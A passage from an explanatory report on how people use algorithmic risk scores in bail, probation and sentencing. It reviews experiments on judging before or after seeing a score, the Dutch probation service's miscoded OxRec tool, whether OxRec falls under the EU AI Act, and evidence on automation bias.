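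In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a short summary of this work, Green and Chen (2020) warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which an organisation adopts an algorithm to improve people's decisions and then asks the same people to correct the algorithm. They also caution that online experiments are no substitute for studying the people who use these tools at work.

A later experiment confirms that Update helps but did not test its lead over other formats. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) had new participants assess the same 300 defendants. The 220 people who judged first and then saw the score averaged 0.770, compared with 0.719 for the 258 people who never saw a score and about 0.80 for the tool. Update again closed about 60% of the gap between unaided people and the tool. The average influence of the score was 0.32, close to the one third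 in the judge example. Noti and Chen did not include a format that showed the score from the start in every case.

### How seldom people change a yes-or-no answer

A judge's final decision is often a choice between two options, and people may shift an estimate without changing their choice. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 people, about three quarters of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right 68% of the time, and could answer again.

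Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi round this to 7% and cite it as evidence that scores have a modest effect. But the figure understates the program's influence, because participants had already given the same answer as the program in 72% of cases. They switched to the program's answer in 340 of the 1,458 cases where they had disagreed with it, or 23%. In the other 50 changes, they abandoned an answer that the program had just supported.

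The agreement rate rose from 71.7% to 77.3%. This increase of 5.6 percentage points equals the effect of showing the printout in Dane County, where the commissioner could see the score before forming a view. The two settings differ too much for the match to prove anything about the order of judging and seeing the score, but it suggests that the change in agreement can also be small when people haven't committed to a judgment first.

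Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. Participants would have reached 68% by copying every prediction, so they achieved less than a fifth of the improvement they could have made that way.

When the program predicted reoffending, seeing its prediction removed a net 26% of participants' disagreements with it (80 of 309). When it predicted no further crime, the figure was 18% (210 of 1,149). Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues nevertheless concluded that a prediction of no further crime had more effect. Participants did move towards "no" twice as often as towards "yes", but they had many more chances to do so because they had expected reoffending far more often than the program did. If judges behaved the same way, a high score would be more likely to change a lenient first judgment than a low score would be to change a harsh one.

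Participants became more confident when the program agreed with them. This is risky when the human and the tool rely on the same facts, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes. Agreement is better evidence that a judge's first estimate is right if the judge based it partly on facts the tool did not have.

In follow-up experiments, participants became more likely to accept the program's prediction only when they were paid to follow it. Telling them the true outcome after each case did not have this effect, and neither did paying them for correct answers. Each version had just 20 participants, so moderate effects could have gone unnoticed.

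### Testing the order itself

To test whether the order of judgment and score matters, an experiment must vary only that order. Fogliato and colleagues did this in 2021 with 531 people recruited online and the records of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Participants estimated each offender's chance of rearrest within three years and also predicted, yes or no, whether the offender would be rearrested in that time. For 25 offenders, about half of the participants saw the tool's probability from the start, and the others saw it only after giving both answers.

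The researchers had expected people who saw the score from the start to stay closer to it, but people who judged first ended up with estimates significantly closer to the tool's. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two groups. Seeing a gap between their own estimate and the tool's may have drawn people's attention to the score, whereas those who saw everything at once could skim past it. However, the people who judged first seldom changed a yes-or-no answer about rearrest to match the tool. They saw only its probability, and many of them already predicted rearrest for offenders whose risk they put well below 50%.

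*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) later questioned whether the two groups really performed alike. It calculated how well a perfectly rational participant could have done in each group and found that the results differed. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that both groups used the score equally well.

Specialists behaved differently from these online participants. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of 40 dogs. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each image, with help from an AI system that flagged the ones it predicted were present. Eleven saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

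The eight who judged first hardly moved. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and revised only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start confirmed 71% of them, compared with 65% in the group that judged first. On the findings where the correct answer was clearest, the order had opposite effects depending on whether the AI was right:

| | Flags shown from the start | Diagnosis first |
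|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small, and a study with 19 people cannot measure them precisely. But they fit the idea that people who judge first are less likely to follow a tool's mistakes and also benefit less from its help. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first, 91% for those who saw the flags from the start and 94% for the AI alone.

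For findings that needed urgent treatment, the order made little difference to how often the radiologists accepted a flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have worked harder on these diagnoses and thought less about the flags. A judge deciding whether to jail someone might do the same, although a hearing of a few minutes leaves less time for care.

The radiologists who judged first also found the tool useful less often, for 17% of the images compared with 36% in the other group. When they disagreed with it, they were less inclined to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They saw the AI's answer only after making a diagnosis, so taking it seriously meant reconsidering that diagnosis.

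Research on interfaces that make users think before they accept advice has found similar results. Such interfaces may ask for a first answer, show advice only on request, or make the user wait for it. According to *Who Goes First?*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who had to answer first relied less on wrong advice. The interfaces also reduced users' trust in the tool and their willingness to work with it. The feedback design might therefore protect a court better against bad scores but lead judges to complain more about the system.

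No comparable test with judges appears in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, and the Dane County trial did not vary the order.

### When the tool predicts better than the human

Van Dijck objects that the feedback design puts the human at the centre of the decision, which makes predictions less accurate if the tool predicts better than the judge. The loss depends on how much more accurate the tool is and how much weight the judge gives the score.

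Suppose the judge's estimates are typically off from the true risk by 20 percentage points, the tool's are typically off by 10, and their errors are unrelated. The typical error of the final estimate then changes with the weight of advice as follows.

| Weight of advice | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 (judge alone) | 20 points |
| 1/3 | 13.7 points |
| 0.6 | 10 points |
| 0.8 | 8.9 points |
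| 1 (score alone) | 10 points |

A judge who gives the score a weight of one third improves a good deal on the first estimate but is still less accurate than the tool. Any weight between 0.6 and 1 would produce a more accurate estimate than either the judge's first estimate or the tool's score, because some of their errors cancel out. If the judge were as accurate as the tool, with a typical error of 10 points, a weight of one third would cut the error to about 7.5. In practice, the gains would be smaller because the judge and the tool both rely on the criminal record, so their errors are likely to be related.

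The experiments support van Dijck's objection when the feedback design is compared with the tool alone, since participants who judged first always ended up less accurate than the tool. But European law does not let a court simply replace the judge with the tool, and people who saw the score from the start were also less accurate than the tool. In Green and Chen's experiment, they were even less accurate than those who judged first. The objection is more convincing as an argument for a strict benchmark, at least where judges have little private information.

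Seeing the score can also make a good first estimate worse. Noti and Chen reanalysed the data from Green and Chen's Update format and found that the first estimate was closer to the outcome than the score was in 36% of cases. In 32% of those cases, the participant's estimate became less accurate after they saw the score. Some of this is luck, because if a defendant with a true risk of 30% stays out of trouble, a guess of 10% counts as more accurate than a correct score of 30%, and moving from that guess towards the score counts as a mistake.

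Noti and Chen tried to prevent the harmful revisions by withholding some scores. Participants always judged first, and saw the score only when a second model predicted that it would improve on their estimate, which happened in 37% of cases. Their final estimates averaged 0.781, against 0.770 for people who saw every score, and the score's average influence rose from 0.32 to 0.81. Better selection does not seem to explain the greater influence, because participants who saw scores in randomly chosen cases gave them almost as much weight (0.77). People may take more notice of advice they see only occasionally.

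The selective version also cut false positives from 38% to 23% of defendants who stayed out of trouble, but raised false negatives from 42% to 51% of those who did not. A court that worries most about wrongful releases might prefer to show every score, even though average accuracy is lower.

Judging first added time in one experiment but little or none in another. In the 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, people who judged first spent an average of 14.9 minutes on the whole task, compared with 11.4 minutes for the others, a difference of about 8 seconds for each of the 25 cases with a second round of questions. The radiologists took about the same time in either order. Neither result is a good guide for a court, where a judge would have to stop before ruling, record an estimate and perhaps explain a revision. Even one extra minute would matter in a bail hearing as short as Dane County's.

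A more recent proposal uses the judge's first judgment without relying on the judge to revise it well. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people advice with combining independent human and AI judgments, and concludes that combining them improves accuracy. One of its tests used yes-or-no predictions from the participants in the 2021 experiment who had judged first. These covered 1,983 offenders, each assessed by at least two people. A court that kept first judgments could try this. Merging the judge's estimate with the score by formula would take the final decision away from the judge, but the court could instead send cases with large gaps between the two to a second judge, who would form a view before seeing either number.

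## The Dutch probation service and the OxRec tool, 2018 to 2026

Dutch probation officers started using OxRec in 2018. They had to form their own view of a person's risk and could reject the score if they explained why. In 2023 and 2024 their final judgment differed from the score in more than a fifth of cases. Yet for about seven years nobody noticed that the software was applying its formulas to the wrong groups of people.

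Inspectors found the errors when they examined the program's code. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security described the errors in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published on 12 February 2026.

### How officers used the score

Three organisations make up the Dutch probation service. Their officers advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service on a person's circumstances, the risk of reoffending and conditions that might reduce it, such as treatment. For each report, an officer completes a questionnaire on nine areas of life, including criminal history, housing, money and addiction. Until February 2026, the officer then entered 13 facts into OxRec.

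The software estimated the risk of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, each within one year and within two. It also gave a risk label for each type. For any reoffending, a risk below 30% was "low", 30% to 50% was "medium" and anything higher was "high". For violent reoffending, the thresholds were 10% and 30%.

The service's instructions were close to the feedback design. Officers were told to compare their own estimate with the score, which the service described as a "mirror" for their judgment. If the two differed, an officer could revise the estimate or keep it and give reasons. But the software displayed the score immediately before officers entered their final judgment, and the Inspectorate describes no step at which they had to record an overall estimate before seeing it. The Inspectorate saw a risk that the score would anchor their judgment.

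Other parts of the procedure came from the benchmark design. Officers had to use OxRec in every case and justify any departure from it, and the software automatically copied the percentage and the label into their report. The service therefore had a "comply or explain" rule, but it kept no record of officers' first judgments.

The training materials were inconsistent. They told officers that the tool only supplemented their judgment and that they could depart from its result, but a podcast from the service's training academy compared the reliability of an officer's own judgment to a coin toss. That comparison was exaggerated, since even the untrained participants in Dressel and Farid's 2018 experiment, who never met the defendants, were right 62% of the time. OxRec's own AUC in the Dutch test was only about 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

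The same podcast suggested that when the tool rates someone as low risk but the officer thinks the risk is medium, the officer should check whether the percentage is only a point or two below the cutoff for medium risk and adjust their professional judgment accordingly. The Inspectorate took this as encouragement to adopt the tool's rating. It could also be sensible advice not to make too much of the difference between 29% and 31%.

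### How much the score counted

In 2023 and 2024, officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year, and their final judgment matched its output in 78% of cases. As in Dane County, the agreement rate does not show how often officers followed the score.

Agreement was higher, at 82.1%, for three tools that officers use with men suspected or convicted of sexual offences: STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. Officers receive about six months of training for these cases and can see how many points each answer adds, so high agreement does not necessarily mean that they understand a tool poorly. However, these tools show only a category, and the categories differ from OxRec's. "High" starts at a risk of 19.6% on STATIC-99R and at 50% on OxRec's general scale, and an officer who uses both could easily overlook this difference.

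A 2021 analysis by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgments. For violent reoffending, the score was the strongest factor. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the score was not decisive.

The inspectors later interviewed five officers. Some of their answers suggest that the score played a larger role. Officers said it counted as much as their own estimate, reduced how much they had to think and explain, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. But some officers also said they still had to justify their estimate in full and could depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to establish which experience was more common.

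### What was wrong with the software

OxRec has separate formulas for people who have been in detention and people who have not. The service's software swapped the two, so it overstated the risk for people who had not been detained and understated it for those who had.

Another error cancelled out the swap for one group. The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, which would have given them the wrong formula, but the swap gave them the right one. Correcting only the swap would therefore have given these people the wrong formula.

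When predicting general reoffending, the software also weighted drug misuse at 0.512 instead of the correct 0.571. In a model like OxRec's, the correct weight multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77, and the wrong one by 1.67. A person who misuses drugs and should have had a risk of 40% would have received about 38%, so this error alone would seldom have changed anyone's category.

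The Dutch version also dropped two of the original tool's inputs. It left out migration background to avoid discrimination, and severe mental illness because the Dutch data did not record it. Developers who remove an input normally refit the model so that the other weights can adjust. Here, the software instead gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one, and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

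Fixed values like these can work for predicting a population's average, but they produce errors for individuals. Someone with psychosis, for example, received a score that was too low. An officer who knew this could have allowed for it in the final judgment. But OxRec still asked whether the person had psychological problems, so an officer might reasonably have assumed that the score already took psychosis into account. The Inspectorate found that officers did not learn enough about the tool to recognise when it was less reliable.

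### What the simulation measured

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each twice, once as the developers intended, including their adjustment for the Netherlands, and once as the service's software calculated it.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a risk that was too low | 75% | 58% |
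| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The software put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. Violent scores were less affected because the formulas for detained and non-detained people differ less for violent reoffending. Some errors in the general score exceeded 15 percentage points.

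The 21% is a share of simulated people, not real ones. The simulation counted each combination once, however rare it is in practice, so half of these people were women and half misused drugs. Presumably half also had a severe mental illness, since the inspectors wanted to measure the effect of leaving it out. If so, the simulation exaggerates how often the scores were too low.

The figure also combines coding errors with the deliberate decision to leave out migration background, but it does not include the effect of changed definitions for 11 of the 13 inputs. For example, the tool's developers counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. The share of real cases with a wrong category could therefore be higher or lower than 21%.

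The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid said in its press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) that the errors had led to wrong risk assessments in about a quarter of recommendations. Its investigation does not support that claim, because the inspectors did not study how the errors affected officers' advice, or what prosecutors and courts did with that advice.

The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate, all for general reoffending, where the errors were larger. Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings, so the true number is probably higher.

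### Why officers could not see the error

With an agreement rate of 78%, officers departed from the score about 9,600 times a year, so they were clearly not approving everything the software produced. But they could not have discovered the swap by reviewing one case at a time.

If the software gave someone a risk of 34% when the correct figure was 39%, the officer had no correct figure to compare it with. An officer who thought the risk was higher would have written down a reason and moved on, because disagreeing with a tool is normal. If the person later reoffended, that would not have shown the score was wrong, since about a third of people with a true risk of 34% reoffend. OxRec's weights are public, but the software did not show officers how much each fact contributed to a score.

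The same error is easy to see in a large group. If a predicted risk of 34% is correct, about 340 of every 1,000 people with that prediction will reoffend, and chance will rarely change that number by more than 30. If their true risk is 39%, about 390 will. Periodic validation, which compares predictions with outcomes, could therefore have revealed the error.

The comparison would have had to separate people who had been detained from those who had not, because the swap pushed their scores in opposite directions and the errors could partly cancel out in the total. It would also have had to check calibration, because the AUC within each group might have looked normal.

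The service did not periodically validate OxRec after introducing it. The developers had tested the tool beforehand using 2011 and 2012 data on 15,401 Dutch people. They found that it greatly overestimated these people's risk, so they lowered all the scores. But they tested the published model, not the software that the service later used, so the accuracy they reported is weak evidence about the scores officers saw.

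A software test would have been quicker because it needs no data on reoffending. A programmer enters details for an invented detainee, calculates the risk from the published formula and checks that the software gives the same answer. This would have exposed the swap before any officer used the tool. The Inspectorate found that too few software tests had been done to catch the errors and that no single person or body was responsible for the algorithms. It recommended verifying the software again after every change to an algorithm. This matters because correcting one error can expose another, as the rule about six months in detention shows.

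The officers' disagreements with the score might also have provided a clue. If officers tended to rate detainees higher than the score did and other people lower, someone who sorted the disagreements by detention status could have noticed the pattern. But this would have worked only if officers trusted their own judgment enough to depart from the score, which the podcast discouraged.

Outside criticism did not lead to a thorough check either. In 2020 van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the estimates by only 0% to 2% on average. The Inspectorate countered that the Netherlands' human rights institute accepts such stand-ins only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions, which an input with so little effect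 is unlikely to do. The institute also regards income as a likely stand-in, and nobody had tested how well OxRec worked without income and the neighbourhood score.

### Whether OxRec is an AI system

The Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act. The Act requires that an AI system infer how to produce its output, and in the Inspectorate's view OxRec meets this requirement because a statistical method derived its weights from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The probation service argued that OxRec is not an AI system because it does not keep learning while in use. Under the Act's definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to.

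Four Dutch professors found this argument plausible but not conclusive in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, a law journal article published in July 2026 (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026). OxRec uses Cox regression, a method from the 1970s in which researchers choose the inputs and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, such as a distinct risk group of young people with many convictions. A court could decide that only systems that can do this "infer" in the Act's sense.

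That distinction is hard to sustain because people routinely describe some equally simple methods as machine learning, including one common in spam filters. Bijlsma and colleagues note that researchers more often distinguish the fields by purpose, using classical statistics mainly to explain relationships and machine learning to predict new cases. By that standard, OxRec is closer to machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines also favour a broad reading, but they are not binding.

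Bijlsma and colleagues are less convinced by the Inspectorate's view that the three tools for sexual offences fall outside the Act because people devised their scoring rules. Those rules also came from statistical research, and the exception for rules written by people seems to be meant for simpler software, such as a program that sorts a customer database.

A broad definition of AI could bring everyday statistics in education, finance and medicine under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect whether someone goes to prison. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the definition.

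If OxRec is an AI system, its legality depends partly on how officers use it. The Inspectorate thinks the AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling does not cover OxRec, because the officer's final estimate also draws on other information. Training that discourages officers from trusting their own judgment weakens that argument. Most of the Act's duties would not apply to OxRec until August 2030, but data protection law already required the service to assess the privacy risks of all four tools, and it had not done so.

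### The suspension and the government's response

The Inspectorate told the service's board about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. In answer to parliamentary questions, the state secretary for justice explained that officers first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of their advice (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*).

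The government announced the suspension in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Officers still complete the structured questionnaire and assess the risk of reoffending, but a colleague's review may now replace the comparison with OxRec. This review may catch mistakes in individual reports, but it would not have caught the swap, because a second officer reading the same file would have had no more reason to suspect the formula than the first.

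The service plans to check the software fully before using OxRec again, set up regular evaluations and investigate the neighbourhood and income inputs. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, the state secretary added that the service would remove inputs only if they led to unjustified distinctions between people, and that officers and scientists would take part in the work. The government had not yet decided whether it agreed that OxRec was an AI system.

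In an internal note, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), officials acknowledged that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial. But the government says it cannot determine whether the errors changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgment afterwards. The state secretary also told parliament that there were no known cases in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier punishment, though this is little reassurance because nobody has studied the effects.

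The government's argument is correct for a single case but less convincing for thousands. If the service kept the answers that officers entered, it could recalculate the scores and identify the people the software had put in the wrong category. If officers' final ratings in those cases matched the wrong category much more often than the right one, the scores had probably influenced the officers. The comparison would have been more direct if the service had also recorded officers' first estimates, as in the feedback design.

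The ministry promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. By early December it had apparently published neither the report nor a date for bringing OxRec back.

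## Automation bias: whether people follow wrong scores

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output more than its reliability warrants. Dutch probation officers usually agreed with scores that their software had miscalculated, but that alone does not prove automation bias. The AI Act's wording is slightly broader, because it covers "automatically relying" on an output as well as over-relying on it. An officer who copies a score without thinking is automatically relying on it, even if the score is correct.

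Suppose a clerk enters another person's conviction into a defendant's record, and the software shows a risk of 60% instead of the correct 30%. An officer using that score could make several kinds of mistakes.

| Response | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Following a wrong score | Sees in the file that the conviction belongs to someone else, but still reports 60% |
| Failing to look for contrary evidence | Reports 60% without opening the file |
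| Rejecting a right score | Reports 60% even after the clerk corrects the record and the software shows 30%, with no facts to support the higher figure |
| Selective adherence | Accepts the 60% because the defendant is poor, but would have checked it for a wealthy one |

Automation bias includes both following a wrong score and failing to look for evidence against it. People also often reject correct scores because of algorithm aversion, a tendency to forgive a computer's mistakes less readily than a person's. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the two as opposites, since automation bias makes people comply too much and algorithm aversion makes them comply too little. Selective adherence, such as trusting high scores for one group but doubting them for another, is harder to spot because the person may still follow a normal share of scores overall.

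### What an agreement rate leaves out

The Dutch officers' final judgment matched the score in 78% of cases. How much the score influenced them depends on how often they would have matched it without seeing it. The effect was small if they would have matched it in 75% of cases, but large if they would have done so in only 50%.

A simple model shows how much. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a judge who complies with the recommendation with a certain probability and otherwise decides independently. Call that probability *c*. Independent decisions often match the recommendation anyway, so *c* is normally lower than the agreement rate, *A*. If independent decisions match in a share *b* of cases, then

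*A* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*, and therefore *c* = (*A* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

With an agreement rate of 78%, *c* is 12% if *b* is 75%, and 56% if *b* is 50%. The Dane County trial measured both rates, and *c* for the commissioner there is about 19%. The Dutch service kept no record of officers' first judgments, so nobody can calculate *c* for them.

The formula assumes that people are equally likely to comply with a score whether or not they agree with it. The 2025 paper also considers judges who respond more to recommendations as they see them in a larger share of their cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases will underestimate its influence in a court that always shows it.

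To detect automation bias, a researcher has to know which scores were wrong and how often people followed them. Even a precise value of *c* is not enough, because complying 56% of the time is sensible if the tool is usually right when it and the officer disagree.

### Recommendations that were right half the time

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, published in November 2026) comes close to measuring whether people follow wrong scores. In the experiment, 48 Americans without relevant expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles the researchers had adapted from Broward County records. Each participant decided 8 cases alone and 16 with a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. In another 32 cases, a chart about the system's supposed ethnic bias accompanied the recommendation.

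The researchers made up the recommendations so that exactly half correctly predicted whether the person in the original record had reoffended. This made them useless as advice, and someone who ignored them would agree with about half, however good their own judgment was. The agreement rate in this study therefore has a known baseline.

Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations they saw without a chart, which makes *c* about 18%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 60.2% alone and 59.4% with the recommendations. Together, the agreement and accuracy figures imply that the advice clearly improved some decisions and worsened others.

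| Recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Right | 68% |
| Wrong | 51% |

Wrong advice raised the error rate from about 40% to 49%, and correct advice lowered it by nearly as much. With only 48 participants, these figures are rough. A real tool would also be right more than half the time, so following it would usually help. But the experiment shows that bad advice can sway people even when their average accuracy stays the same.

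Earlier work found more evidence of people rejecting correct scores. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people online in June 2018 to estimate the risk that defendants would be rearrested or miss court. Each participant assessed 25 defendants from a set of 500, and a randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. On the same scale as in their other experiments, where 1 is perfect, participants averaged 0.756 without the risk score and 0.786 with it, while the tool alone reached 0.807.

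On average, the score moved estimates 61% of the way from those of unaided participants to the tool's prediction. Green and Chen point out that people therefore gave it more weight than their own judgment. This was not excessive, because the tool was the better predictor. The 10 participants who said they followed it completely averaged 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the 9 who said they ignored it. These groups are tiny, but the result fits the overall pattern that most people would have done better by relying on the tool more.

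Participants were poor at judging how much they should rely on the tool. It happened to do much better on some sets of 25 defendants than on others, with averages from 0.69 to 0.91, but people's ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had done. Those who felt most confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. Yet participants could generally tell how strongly the score had influenced them. The AI Act's call for overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely may therefore not be enough, because a person can know that a score is influencing them without knowing whether it should.

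### Following some scores more than others

Green and Chen also compared the score's influence on estimates for Black and white defendants. Its influence was the same for both groups when the score was lower than unaided participants' average estimate. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. It raised the average estimate by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants, a difference of only 1.3 points.

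People who saw the score also went above it more often for Black defendants (30% of estimates) than for white defendants (22%). Black defendants in the data had more earlier arrests and convictions, and participants tended to add risk for these even though the tool had already counted them. Race itself did not explain the departures once the researchers accounted for other facts. A court could reduce this double counting by showing officers what the score already includes.

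Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence in a set of Dutch experiments, published in 2023, and found no evidence of automation bias. In the first experiment, 605 participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They followed it to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Laux and Ruschemeier nevertheless cite this work when they list public administration among the fields where researchers have demonstrated automation bias.

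The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made civil servants wary.

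These experiments tested whether people follow a computer more than they follow a person, so a participant who trusted both far too much would not have counted as biased. This matters for courts because judges may also defer to people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount a 1975 study in which judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who switches from relying on the prosecutor to relying on a score is no more deferential than before.

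In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a defendant in a fictional case. The defendant was relatively poor in some versions and relatively affluent in others, and only some judges received a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

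The experiment did not involve wrong scores, so it did not test automation bias. Its result could reflect selective adherence, if judges took the assessment as reassurance about one defendant and as a warning about the other. Alternatively, a defendant's poverty may have made judges more sympathetic until the assessment turned their attention to risk.

### When a score makes risk matter more

A score can change a decision by changing the judge's estimate of the risk or the weight the judge gives that risk against other aims, such as protecting the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, note that neither the experiment with 340 judges nor an earlier one with 83 law students could separate these effects.

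The researchers designed their own experiment, with 2,140 people recruited online in May 2020. About half dealt with pretrial release and the rest with government loans for home improvements. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see a risk score or not, and to either estimate risks or make decisions. Nobody did both, because asking the deciders for an estimate would have drawn their attention to risk. The researchers used the average estimate for each defendant as a measure of how risky the deciders thought that defendant was.

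In the pretrial cases, the score lowered the average risk estimate from 40.6% to 38.9% and the detention rate from 44.5% to 42.1%. It also made decisions depend more on risk.

| Risk as participants saw it | Chance of detention without the score | Chance of detention with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

The researchers estimate that this change in the weight given to risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates by 1.9 percentage points. In the loan cases, the score lowered participants' average estimate of risk much further, from 38.5% to 24.3%. They should then have rejected fewer applications, but the rejection rate stayed about the same (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). When participants thought an applicant's risk was 30%, they rejected 9% of applications without the score and 19% with it.

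Part of the pretrial result may be a statistical artifact. People who see no score give more scattered estimates, which alone would make their decisions look less closely tied to the average estimate. The loan result is harder to explain this way, because participants became more cautious even about applicants they saw as low risk.

If judges react similarly, an accurate score could make a court's policy stricter towards some defendants without anyone having chosen that policy. Judges might not notice the change. Participants who had seen the score gave it more weight in their decisions but expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Checking whether people catch wrong scores would not reveal this effect, which can occur even when the score is accurate.

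### Why researchers and lawyers disagree

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges, and that this should ease fears in legal circles. They note that judges often reject recommendations, that the Dane County trial found no significant effect on errors, and that the influence of Virginia's sentencing tool declined over time. Laux and Ruschemeier regard automation bias as well documented in other fields, such as medicine and aviation, and ask whether the law should regulate it as a risk in its own right. They quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment.

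The evidence from courts makes it unlikely that judges always follow the scores, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they follow wrong ones. A judge who rejects 30 out of 100 recommendations might still accept every wrong one. In Dane County, the good and bad influences of the scores may have cancelled out, as they did in the parole experiment. In Virginia, judges may have stopped following the tool's good recommendations along with its bad ones.

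The legal scholars' evidence has a different weakness. Much of it comes from jobs unlike a judge's. In court, the defence lawyer has a reason to challenge a score that is too high, and the prosecutor has a reason to challenge one that is too low. Few pilots or radiologists work with people whose role is to challenge the computer's output.

Some of the disagreement also comes from asking different questions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise what happened with a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Legislators have to write rules for every setting where someone might use a score, including the worst-run ones, and even a rare danger can justify a rule.

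Several differences between settings probably matter:

- **Who decides.** Judges have a professional reason to resist. Green and Chen cite fieldwork in which judges disliked the idea of risk tools replacing them or monitoring them. People recruited online have no such stake. But legal training does not remove the pull of a number. Englich and colleagues (2006), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list among the evidence on anchoring, found that even irrelevant numbers influenced experts' sentencing decisions.
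- **The tool's standing.** An elected judge can dismiss a score in public. A probation officer works for the organisation that chose the tool, which may also encourage officers to trust it, as some of the Dutch training did.
- **Workload.** *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. A bail hearing of a few minutes is therefore a worse place to catch an error than a sentencing hearing with a full report.
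- **The design in use.** Under a strict benchmark, an officer may know that a score is wrong and still report it because a departure needs a supervisor's approval. This looks like automation bias in the records, but the cause is the rule, and a warning about psychology would not help.

People sometimes catch wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff at an American child-protection hotline whose software had displayed some scores incorrectly. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though rejecting it could require a supervisor's approval. They may have had other information that made some errors stand out, unlike the Dutch officers, who saw a plausible percentage.

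On this evidence, wrong advice can clearly mislead laypeople, but whether it misleads judges is still largely unknown. The studies of judges have mostly measured how much a score changes decisions, and a score with a modest average effect can still do harm in the cases where it is wrong.

### Testing with known errors

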